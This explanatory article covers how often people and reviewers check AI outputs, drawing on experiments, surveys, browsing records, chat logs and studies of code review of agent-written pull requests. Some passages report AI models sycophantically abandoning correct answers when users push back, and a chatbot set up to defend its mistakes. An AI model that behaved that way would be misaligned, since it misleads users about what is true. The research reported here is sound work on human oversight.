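# Whether people and AI agents check AI outputs before relying on them or passing them on

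## What counts as checking an AI output

Checking, or verification, is what a person or another program does to catch errors in an AI output before anyone uses it. The outputs include text, figures and code from chatbots, coding assistants and AI search engines. Most of these products run on large language models, which generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Some of their answers are false but still read fluently. Psychologists studied how pilots and doctors respond to automated aids long before chatbots existed. The subject now also includes AI agents, systems that take several steps towards a goal using tools or other agents, because they too receive AI outputs and build on them.

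Suppose an employee writing a report asks a chatbot how large the European heat pump market was last year. The chatbot returns a figure in euros with a link. The employee pastes the figure into the report, a manager skims the report and sends it to a client, and the client plans a budget around the figure. The figure is wrong, and somebody could have found that out at each hand-off, the point where one person or agent passes work to the next.

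A check is any step that could show an AI output to be wrong before somebody uses it. Tidying the grammar around a market-size figure is not a check, because it can't show that the figure is wrong. A manager's skim is a weak check if the manager would notice a figure ten times too large.

### Reliance, distrust and automation bias

Reliance means acting on an AI output or building further work on it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliance, an act that an observer can record, from trust, which is an attitude. The employee may distrust the chatbot and still rely on it by pasting the figure. Forwarding means passing an AI output, or work that contains it, to another person or agent, as the manager does here.

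Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong. Rejecting an output that is right is what most researchers call underreliance, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the two as a pair. The distinction goes back at least to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation, as *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) recounts. Both definitions depend on whether the output was right, so an employee who pastes a correct figure from a chatbot without looking at it has been lucky but has not over-relied on it. Experimenters therefore often plant errors themselves. Liu and colleagues gave 77 participants a chatbot with plausible mistakes in its answers, then measured how far the mistakes carried over into the participants' rankings, summaries and travel plans.

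Needless distrust can also mean losing many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a system that withholds any answer in which its confidence is low. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% this way meant throwing out 52% of the correct answers.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the usual definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice.

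An experiment with radiologists suggests how strongly AI suggestions can bias people. In a study described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the AI product did not exist and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI and are a poor guide to error rates in real clinics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people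 are for the result.

### Five kinds of check

The employee has roughly five ways to check the market figure, ordered here from least to most effort. This order holds for most office work, though redoing a sum can take less time than finding a second source.

The easiest check is to read the answer and ask whether it is plausible. This exposes contradictions, absurd magnitudes and claims that clash with what the reader already knows, but not wrong figures that look plausible. Even AI models set up as sceptical checkers have this problem. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), they caught 71–98% of altered percentages, where the alteration was often glaring, but only 49–86% of altered dollar amounts. People who lack expertise in the subject have little besides the prose to go on. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), participants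 read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. The models in that study are old, but better models may not remove the difficulty, since their mistakes are just as well written.

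Asking the same AI again takes only a few more seconds, but whether it helps depends heavily on the model, and a changed answer is poor evidence that the first one was wrong. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?". Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 correct answers to 174 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 131 to 132, but GPT-5.2 dropped from 133 to 67 because it abandoned 72 correct answers and fixed only six wrong ones. When the follow-up was "You are wrong!", Claude fell to 49 correct answers. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) also found that models differed, using about 760,000 replayed exchanges with eleven frontier models. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without any written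 working.

Getting the same answer again is poor evidence that it is right. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested 81 trivia questions that a small open model still got wrong when asked a second time. Repeating the question for several more turns corrected two of the answers, and asking in a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer fixed 75–95% of them, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't do that. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. Among the open models tested, larger ones did not make these errors less often, and a method that looks for disagreement between attempts detected them about as well as guessing, or worse. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the chatbot had instructions to defend its mistakes. A small group of participants who relied heavily on it hesitated before asking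 it a question, then accepted its answer.

A second AI model can expose an error if it happens to know the answer, but if it doesn't, it may agree with the wrong answer and appear to confirm it. Tan and colleagues found that when one model consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, a larger model from another family shared that consistent error only 9.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that erred on multiple-choice law questions chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The 9.6% measures how often a second model shares an error at all, while the 87% measures how often models agree once both are wrong, with only a few wrong options to choose from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to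 agree more in their errors, which makes it risky to rely on a majority vote among the best models.

Opening the cited source takes minutes and can show that the source doesn't exist or that it doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes these two faults. Neither is rare. An audit by Xu and colleagues, reported in the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), classed about 11% of 98,020 separate claims in AI search answers as insufficiently supported. Opening the source cannot expose an error in the source itself, or a source that answers a slightly different question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. A BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant mariners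 at 7%, but chatbots asked about the article answered from English-language sources that put it at 10–12%. A reader who followed the link would have found that the source agreed with the wrong answer.

Consulting an independent source would have revealed that discrepancy. For the heat pump figure, that might mean finding a trade association's statistics without the chatbot's help. It is hard to know whether a second source is independent, because two articles may copy the same press release. Some sources may also be AI output. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 712 queries through four AI search engines. Of the unique sources the engines cited, a detection tool labelled about 16% as AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate, but its agreement with a chatbot is weaker evidence than a statistician's would be.

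Recomputing or testing usually takes more effort than other checks and, where it applies, is the strongest. The employee can add up national sales figures, and a programmer can run the code on inputs with known results. This exposes errors in a calculation or program even when the accompanying explanation is persuasive. But it doesn't show whether the inputs were the right ones, and it covers only the cases somebody thought to try. A correct sum of the wrong year's sales is still the wrong answer, and many claims, such as what a minister said on Tuesday, can't be checked this way.

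### How many errors remain

Three quantities determine how many errors get past a round of checking. The error rate *e* is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone checks. The check rate *v* is the share of outputs that someone checks before using or forwarding them. The detection rate *d* is the share of checked wrong outputs that the check exposes. For example, the best of six AI models in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) caught about 72% of the false or unsupported answers in real conversations.

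Suppose a firm's staff take 1,000 figures from a chatbot and 100 are wrong (*e* = 10%). They check half the figures (*v* = 50%), including 50 of the wrong ones. They spot 60% of the wrong figures they check (*d*), so they correct 30. That leaves 70 wrong figures, or 7% of the total.

In general, the share of outputs that are wrong, checked and exposed is *e* × *v* × *d*. Subtracting it from the errors at the start gives the residual error:

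residual error = *e* − *evd* = *e*(1 − *vd*)

Because *v* and *d* are multiplied, a high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other. If the staff checked every figure with the same mediocre check, 4% would still be wrong, and if they used a perfect check on half of the figures, 5% would still be wrong.

The formula rests on assumptions that often fail in practice. One is that whoever finds an error corrects it. If the staff delete the 30 bad figures instead, 970 remain, of which 70 (7.2%) are wrong. This changes the result only slightly, but it changes far more if someone notices an error and forwards the figure anyway.

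A more serious assumption is that right and wrong outputs are equally likely to be checked. If errors tend to look odd, people will check them more often than other outputs. If they check 80% of the wrong figures, the residual error in the example falls to 5.2%. If errors look especially plausible and people check only 20% of them, it rises to 8.8%. Staff may be checking half of all figures in both cases, so the two can't be distinguished by the number of checks alone.

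The formula also leaves out the damage that a check can do to correct outputs. GPT-5.2 initially got 67 of 200 answers wrong (*e* = 33.5%). When asked "Are you sure?" about every answer, it corrected six errors but abandoned 72 correct answers. The formula gives a residual error of 30.5%, but the actual figure was 66.5%. A fuller version adds the term (1 − *e*)*vf*, where *f* is the share of correct outputs that a check turns into wrong ones. When a person checks against a reliable source, *f* is probably close to zero, and the simple formula is enough.

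### Error rates in a 2026 test of chatbots

For some questions *e* is now fairly low, and all this would matter little if it were negligible. Suzgun and colleagues tested six commercial chatbots, with web search switched on, over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they generated five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News stories in six languages, for a total of 2,100 questions. The table gives their results, and its last column applies the formula at *v* = 50% and *d* = 60%.

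| Chatbot | Accuracy | Responses with a citation | Error rate *e* | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 15.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | 31.0% | 21.7% |

On these numbers, a user who never checked Gemini 3 Flash would end up with fewer errors than one who checked half of GPT-5's answers. Users could not tell which chatbot to check from how often it cited sources. GPT-5 cited a source in nearly every response but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and ranked third. Across the six systems, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31 (p = 0.54), but six systems are too few to rule out a relationship.

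Error rates in everyday use are probably higher than those in the table. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated one day's questions without answer options, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. BBC stories are also easier to find on the web than most. On the other hand, the results describe the versions on sale in February 2026, and questions about the day's news are harder than questions about settled facts in one respect, because the model has to find the answer online.

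The error rate also depends on the person asking. In a smaller set of English questions, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail of the story that a user might misremember. The four chatbots they tested scored 88–96% on the original questions and 19–70% on the changed ones.

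## How often people check answers and documents

In the worked examples above, we assumed that people check half of what an AI gives them, but published figures vary widely. In one survey, 66% of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it. In another, 17.4% of AI users said they always verify. In a record of real Google searches, people opened a source cited in an AI summary in 1% of visits. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers counted, and some comes from the difference between what people do and what they report.

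### What people say in surveys

The 66% comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, which paid for the study together with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They asked employees who used AI how often at work they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". Of those who answered, 34% said never, 24% rarely and 42% sometimes or more often. The 66% is everyone who didn't say never, so it includes people who skipped a check only once.

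Gillespie and colleagues also asked how often employees "verify the accuracy of AI output before using it", and about 56% said most of the time or always. Since 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, at least 22% must have given both answers, assuming that the same people answered both questions. Both answers can be true of the same person, such as someone who checks nineteen outputs out of twenty.

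The 66% is the share of employees who have at least once trusted the output of AI tools, including language models, without checking it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) misquotes it as the share who trust the output of language models without checking it, which implies a habit and leaves out other AI tools.

*AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports a survey that asked about checking more directly. In the second half of April 2026, the polling company Opinium asked 899 British university students and 837 UK workers, all of whom use AI, how often they "check or verify the output before using it" for work or study tasks. The question gave "checking original sources or references" as an example. Among workers, 44% said they usually or always check, as did 43% of students. Workers were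 more likely than students to say they always check (20% compared with 15%), but also more likely to say they never do (10% compared with 4%).

Among these respondents, 37% of students and 30% of workers had received factual errors from an AI, and 31% of students and 18% of workers had received invented sources, quotes or statistics. The true shares are probably higher, because people who seldom check will miss some errors. In each group, more than half of those who described the effect of such problems said it was a minor inconvenience at most, which may be one reason so many check only sometimes.

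The 17.4% figure is weaker evidence. It comes from *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a press release from the marketing firm Clear Spark Digital, which surveyed 2,127 US adults in April 2026 through Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online research. Among AI users, 17.4% said they always verify, about 12% said they rarely or never do, and about 70% fell in between. Only 2.4% of the sample had never used an AI tool to find information, so the respondents probably use AI more than the American public does. The press release also omits the exact wording of the question.

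In a follow-up question about how they verify answers, 72% of respondents said they use Google, 46% look at the sources the AI cites, 41% ask the same AI a follow-up question and 15% ask a different AI. Some of the people who "always verify" may therefore only be asking the same chatbot again, which is one of the weaker checks.

The surveys look more consistent once the answers are grouped by what they measure.

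| What the answer measures | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Has ever relied on AI output without evaluating it | Employees in 47 countries (Gillespie and colleagues) | 66% |
| Verifies most of the time or always | Employees in 47 countries (Gillespie and colleagues) | about 56% |
| Checks usually or always | UK workers (Policy Institute) | 44% |
| Checks usually or always | British students (Policy Institute) | 43% |
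| Always checks | UK workers (Policy Institute) | 20% |
| Always checks | British students (Policy Institute) | 15% |
| Always verifies | US adults who use AI (Clear Spark Digital) | 17.4% |
| Rarely or never checks | UK workers (Policy Institute) | 25% |
| Rarely or never checks | British students (Policy Institute) | 19% |
| Rarely or never verifies | US adults who use AI (Clear Spark Digital) | about 12% |

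Between 15% and 20% of people say they always check, and roughly half say they do so at least usually. Unlike these figures, the share who have ever skipped a check grows with use. Suppose a person checks each output with probability *v*, independently of the others. The chance that they never skip a check in *n* outputs is *v*ⁿ. For someone who checks 95% of the time, the chance of having skipped at least one check is 40% after ten outputs and over 99% after a hundred. The 66% who have ever skipped a check could therefore rise every year as people use AI more, even if nobody became less careful.

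These figures are shares of people, whereas the check rate *v* in the formula for residual error is a share of outputs. A rough conversion depends on what people mean by words such as "sometimes". If "usually" means 80% of the time, "sometimes" 40% and "rarely" 10%, the average worker in the Policy Institute's survey would check 53% of outputs. If the same words mean 60%, 20% and 5%, the average falls to 41%. So the assumption that people check half of all outputs is close to what they claim about themselves. The share of outputs checked could be lower than the average across people, because frequent users receive more of the outputs and may check less often. In Clear Spark Digital's survey, 14% of daily users said they always verify, compared with 17.4% of all users.

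### What browsing records show

In 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. These adults made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Pew's researchers repeated the searches in April, and 12,593 of them, or 18%, produced an AI summary.

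People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when the page had no summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. Pew counted a session as over when the person left the browser for five seconds or more.

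These comparisons could mislead, because Google doesn't add summaries at random. Only 8% of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches with ten words or more, and people may behave differently after a long search whether or not a summary appears. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses the March 2025 records with a regression that adjusts for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. For the regression's baseline type of search, the odds of clicking on a result were about half as high when a summary appeared, and the odds of ending the session were about 1.6 times as high. For questions, the odds of ending the session were only about 1.2 times as high. The researchers don't claim that the summaries caused these differences. Google may show summaries mostly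 on searches that a single sentence can settle, and adjusting for length and grammar may not fully account for that.

People may check an AI summary without clicking a source it cites. They may know enough to judge the answer, or they may compare it with the text of the search results underneath. They may also run another search, which Pew recorded as staying on Google, or go directly to a website they trust, which Pew recorded as leaving for a different site. About two-thirds of all searches, with or without a summary, ended in one of these two ways. Pew also matched clicks against at most three cited sources per summary, and on a phone the page may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". The 1% therefore measures how often people opened a cited source straight away, and the share of summaries that people checked in some way must be higher.

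Clicking a source link does not prove that someone checked the answer, since people also open links to read more about a subject. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* suggests that this is common. For the report, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Among those who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the previous week, 46% of people who trusted such answers said they always or often clicked through to the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to check the answers, those who distrusted them would probably click more. But the Reuters Institute also suggests that people may come to trust the answers because they open the sources and find that they match.

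### Whether the surveys and the records agree

Overall, 33% of those who had seen an AI search answer told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click on its links, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never. These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's tracking data, in which clicks followed 1% of the summaries. If the third who said always or often clicked in even half of the cases, and made as many searches as everyone else, clicks would follow at least 16%. The Reuters Institute warns that people's answers may not match their behaviour, but it describes its results as broadly in line with Pew's.

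There is a similar gap in a survey of 1,000 US adults (Tobitt, 2025, *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*). In that survey, 13.3% said they click on a website link every time they have read an AI summary, and another 30.5% said they often do. The question also covered links in the ordinary search results, so the fair comparison is with all clicks in Pew's data, where people clicked a link in about 9% of visits.

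Some of the gap probably comes from how people remember rare events. About 58% of Pew's panel, or some 520 people, made at least one search that produced a summary, and they averaged around 24 such searches each during the month. If people open a cited source in 1% of these searches, a typical person would do so once every few months. Someone who remembers two or three such occasions could truthfully answer "sometimes".

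People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous for this reason and still expected people to understate careless use. In the survey, 47% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that others might consider inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of other people doing so. The gap is only weak evidence of understatement, because many people can know about the same employee's inappropriate use.

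In a small experiment, people asked to judge the accuracy of chatbots' answers checked few of the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots, study the answers and judge their accuracy. The instructions didn't mention the references. The students looked most at ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate, and for some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, they may have felt they knew enough to judge without a source.

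### What chat logs show

Companies that run chatbots can see what users say to them after an answer, which browsing records don't show. In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. (A footnote dates the week to 2025, apparently by mistake.) It used 11 classifiers, each a separate run of the model Claude Sonnet 4 that read a conversation and marked whether one type of behaviour was present. These behaviours included users checking facts, questioning Claude's reasoning and pointing out missing context.

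In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude made what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, program or interactive tool. Users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format in these conversations than in others. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

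Anthropic suggests that people may see less need to question something that looks finished. It also gives two less worrying explanations. People may ask for artifacts when factual precision matters less, such as when they design an app's layout, or they may check the artifacts outside the chat.

Checks made outside the conversation are a serious problem for any study of this kind. A user who runs the program, opens a source in another tab or asks a colleague leaves no trace in the log, so the log misses some of the strongest checks. The classifiers mostly detect users putting doubts or questions back to Claude, which is one of the weakest ways to check, because a chatbot's second answer is poor evidence about its first. The distortion is probably worst for programs, because running a program is an easy and effective check. The 3.7-point drop shows that people talk about facts less when Claude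 makes an artifact, but they may check the artifact just as much.

The choice of conversations probably biases the results in the opposite direction. Anthropic kept only conversations with several exchanges, which excluded people who took the first answer and left. In 85.7% of the sample, the user built on earlier answers and refined them, and users who did this were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. Visible checking is therefore likely to be rarer across all of Claude's conversations than in the sample.

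The classifiers may also be inaccurate. Anthropic showed that their results changed little from day to day and across six languages, but a classifier could make the same mistake every day and in every language.

### What makes people check more

People who explain why they check some answers and not others often mention what is at stake. Ryser and colleagues received complete answers from 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, in an online survey in December 2024 and January 2025. About 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation, mostly in reply to open questions, so others may do the same without mentioning it. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported only 70–80% trust when the answer had to be correct. Some respondents to the Reuters Institute's survey said they treat an AI answer as a first pass and then look elsewhere,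 particularly on health and politics. *I surveyed 2,127 people about AI search. Here's what surprised me most* (2026), which discusses Clear Spark Digital's survey, defends checking according to the stakes, on the grounds that nobody needs to verify the year a film came out.

People probably check more when the stakes are higher, but this evidence is self-reported. Neither Pew nor Anthropic separated important questions from trivial ones, so their data can't show how much more often people check when an error would be serious. People can also misjudge the stakes. An employee may see a market figure as background for a report and not know that a client will plan a budget around it.

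The subject of a question matters partly because it affects how well people can judge the answer themselves. One of Ryser's respondents would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions in unfamiliar areas, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. It is unclear how common this is. More than half of the participants who had noticed false answers said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, a method that works best for people who know the subject.

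Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how critically employees engage with AI, a measure that includes verifying its output. The strongest predictor was how well employees said they understood AI and could use it (coefficient 0.41). Employees also reported more critical engagement if they had seen benefits from AI at work (0.21) or if their employers had rules and oversight for AI (0.11). Some of these links may be artificial because the same people supplied all the answers. A person who likes to appear competent could exaggerate both their knowledge of AI and how carefully they check it.

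The results for training show how unclear the evidence is. Among employees with some AI training, 53% said they engage critically with AI most of the time or always, compared with 40% of those without training. Trained employees were also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%). They use AI more, which gives them more chances to misuse it, but Gillespie and colleagues still found a difference after allowing for how often people used it. The survey can't show whether training changed anyone's behaviour, because people who already use AI heavily may be more likely to sign up for training.

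Trust appears to reduce checking. In the same model, employees who trusted AI more reported less critical engagement, with a coefficient of −0.24. Clear Spark Digital found that 9% of respondents had made decisions using AI while rarely or never verifying it. About 90% of this group trusted AI at least as much as Google, compared with 68% of the whole sample. The Reuters Institute found that trusting people click on more links, which conflicts with these results only if people click in order to check.

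There is little evidence that people check more after an AI has misled them. In the model by Gillespie and colleagues, negative effects from AI at work, such as extra stress or privacy risks, predicted slightly more critical engagement (0.06). Ryser and colleagues asked specifically about false answers. About half of their participants said that such answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of the last group apparently lost their trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a false answer. People in this group might also use the chatbot less rather than check its answers more.

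Younger people appear more careful than older people in one survey and less careful in another. In the Reuters Institute's survey, nearly 40% of people aged 18 to 24 said they often click through from AI search answers, compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 65% of employees under 35 reported careless or inappropriate use of AI, compared with half or fewer of older employees. Both results could easily be true, because clicking on links and breaking a company's rules on AI are very different behaviors.

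Pressure at work may also lead people to skip checks. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees who felt more strain reported more careless use of AI (a correlation of 0.31). Strain could leave people with less time to check, but missed mistakes could also add to the strain. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations, but an experiment that randomly assigned people to different deadlines or interfaces could.

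## How often developers review code and agents' actions

Software work leaves better records of checking than most other uses of AI. Code-hosting websites log every proposed change and every comment on it, and some coding tools log each approval and refusal. Researchers can use these logs to count reviews without relying on people's memories, but they can't tell from a log how carefully anyone read.

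A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base. The author, who may be a person or an AI agent, submits the changed lines with a description. Reviewers can comment on particular lines, ask for revisions, and approve or reject the change. Once the change is accepted, someone merges it into the code that everyone on the project uses. A permission prompt comes earlier, while a coding agent is working. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. When it needs permission, it stops, shows the action it is about to take, and waits for the user to approve or refuse. In both cases, a person can click "approve" without checking anything.

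### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each project had at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. For 61.4% of the requests, the logs contained no review. Of the 12,975 requests with a review, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI, 31.1% by both people and AI, and 10.1% only by people. A person visibly took part in reviewing 15.9% of all the requests.

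On their own, these figures can't show that people neglect agents' code, because people may neglect each other's code just as much. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared agent-written and human-written requests within the same repositories. (A repository holds the code of one project.)

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests compared | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
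| A person visibly took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Of those with a review: AI only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Of those with a review: people and AI | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Of those with a review: people only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

In these repositories, agent-written code was slightly more likely to be reviewed than human-written code. People took part in reviews about equally often for both, but reviews by people alone, without AI, were about three times as common for human-written code.

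Much of the 61.4% seems to reflect which projects the sample included. If we subtract the repositories in the comparison from the full sample, 74% of the remaining agent-written requests had no recorded review, compared with 28.9% of those in the comparison. Some projects outside the comparison may have one person directing an agent and nobody else to review the result.

About 26% of people's comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 1.6% on human-written requests. Someone who gives such an instruction may have read the code and found a fault, or may only be passing on an automatic warning. Duma and colleagues counted comments such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks" as human review, so people probably evaluated the code in fewer than 30% of the requests where their comments are the only evidence.

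The logs can also undercount checks, because a maintainer who reads a change, finds nothing wrong and merges it without comment leaves no record of having checked it. Duma and colleagues counted such changes as unreviewed, and they didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

A second study that started from the same collection of agent-written requests found a much larger gap. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) added 174,567 human-written requests from the same repositories and period, then checked whether a person other than the author had commented on or reviewed each one. No one had done so for 79% of the merged requests that people wrote with an agent, compared with 19.8% of those that people wrote alone. But when the agent opened the request from its own account, fewer than 2% of merged requests had no such comment or review.

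This odd pattern may come from how the researchers decided who authored each request. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change and reads the result. If the developer opens the request, they did that reading before the log begins, and their later comments don't count as outside review. If the agent opens the request, the same developer counts as an outside reviewer. The 79% and the 2% may partly describe the same behaviour.

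The tasks may differ too. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents mainly for easy changes, which would need less review, but they didn't test this. Their human-written requests include nearly everything people submitted. Duma and colleagues used a smaller sample from a dataset that selects human-written requests to resemble the agents' requests, which makes their comparison fairer, though still imperfect.

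The AI-assisted requests that got the least attention apparently came from newcomers. Among contributors with no earlier code in a project, 87% of merged requests had no outside response, and merging took about four hours on average. It would be surprising if so many maintainers accepted strangers' code this quickly, so some of the newcomers may have been established members using a second username. Gao and colleagues didn't try to link usernames that belonged to the same person.

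### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

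The number of requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of all requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

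The GitHub studies may miss many such silent approvals, because a log of comments doesn't include them. But silent approvals are probably more common at a company with a formal review process than in a volunteer project.

If the shares and the growth in requests are measured from the same starting point, the number of requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without commenting about doubled.

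It is unclear whether the check rate *v* fell. At least 89% of requests had some kind of review before the change, and at least 84% did afterwards, because AI reviewed that many. If every review and approval counts as a check, *v* may have risen. The effect on residual error then depends mostly on whether AI reviewers detect as many errors as the people they replaced, and on how many silent approvals involved any reading.

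Reviewers didn't treat AI-authored code more leniently. When He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge or rejection. In the same-repository comparison on GitHub, people also took part about equally often whoever had written the code. The decline in human review at this company is more likely due to the growing volume than to special trust in AI.

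Human review didn't get faster either. For requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth at first took about 63 hours or more from the first saved change to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company reduced its overall delays by letting more requests skip this kind of review, and late in the period it began using AI review and automatic approval for some of them.

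He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of requests than before. Developers opened bug fixes after AI-authored requests no more often than the general increase in their activity would predict. AI reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention, or many of the earlier human reviews may have caught little. But both measures depend on somebody noticing an error, which may take longer when fewer people read the code, and the researchers had no records of outages or other defects.

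The company also had many new repositories and no limits on AI spending, so its experience may not be typical. He and colleagues describe how review changed but don't estimate how much of the change AI caused, and some of it may have come from company policy.

Developers at a much larger company report similar pressure. *Level Up!* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a multinational software company in July and August 2026 and interviewed another 24. Of those who answered the question, 35% said that at least half the time they had reviewed a request less thoroughly than they wanted. 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said less often. About 41% felt pressure at least half the time to review faster. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". The response rate was only about 9%,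 and developers who were unhappy with reviewing may have been more likely to answer.

Most respondents (82%) had used AI for review, but they found it slightly harder to keep up with reviews than those who hadn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, which could explain the difference even if the tools didn't make keeping up harder. Most users thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%) and made them faster (68%).

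Some reviewers also forward AI output without checking it. Among developers who described how they use AI for review, 23% had it post comments automatically and unedited. The code's author then has to judge whether the comments are right. Of developers who had encountered AI-generated comments on requests they were reviewing, 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, though they may not have checked every one.

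### Developers' own accounts of checking

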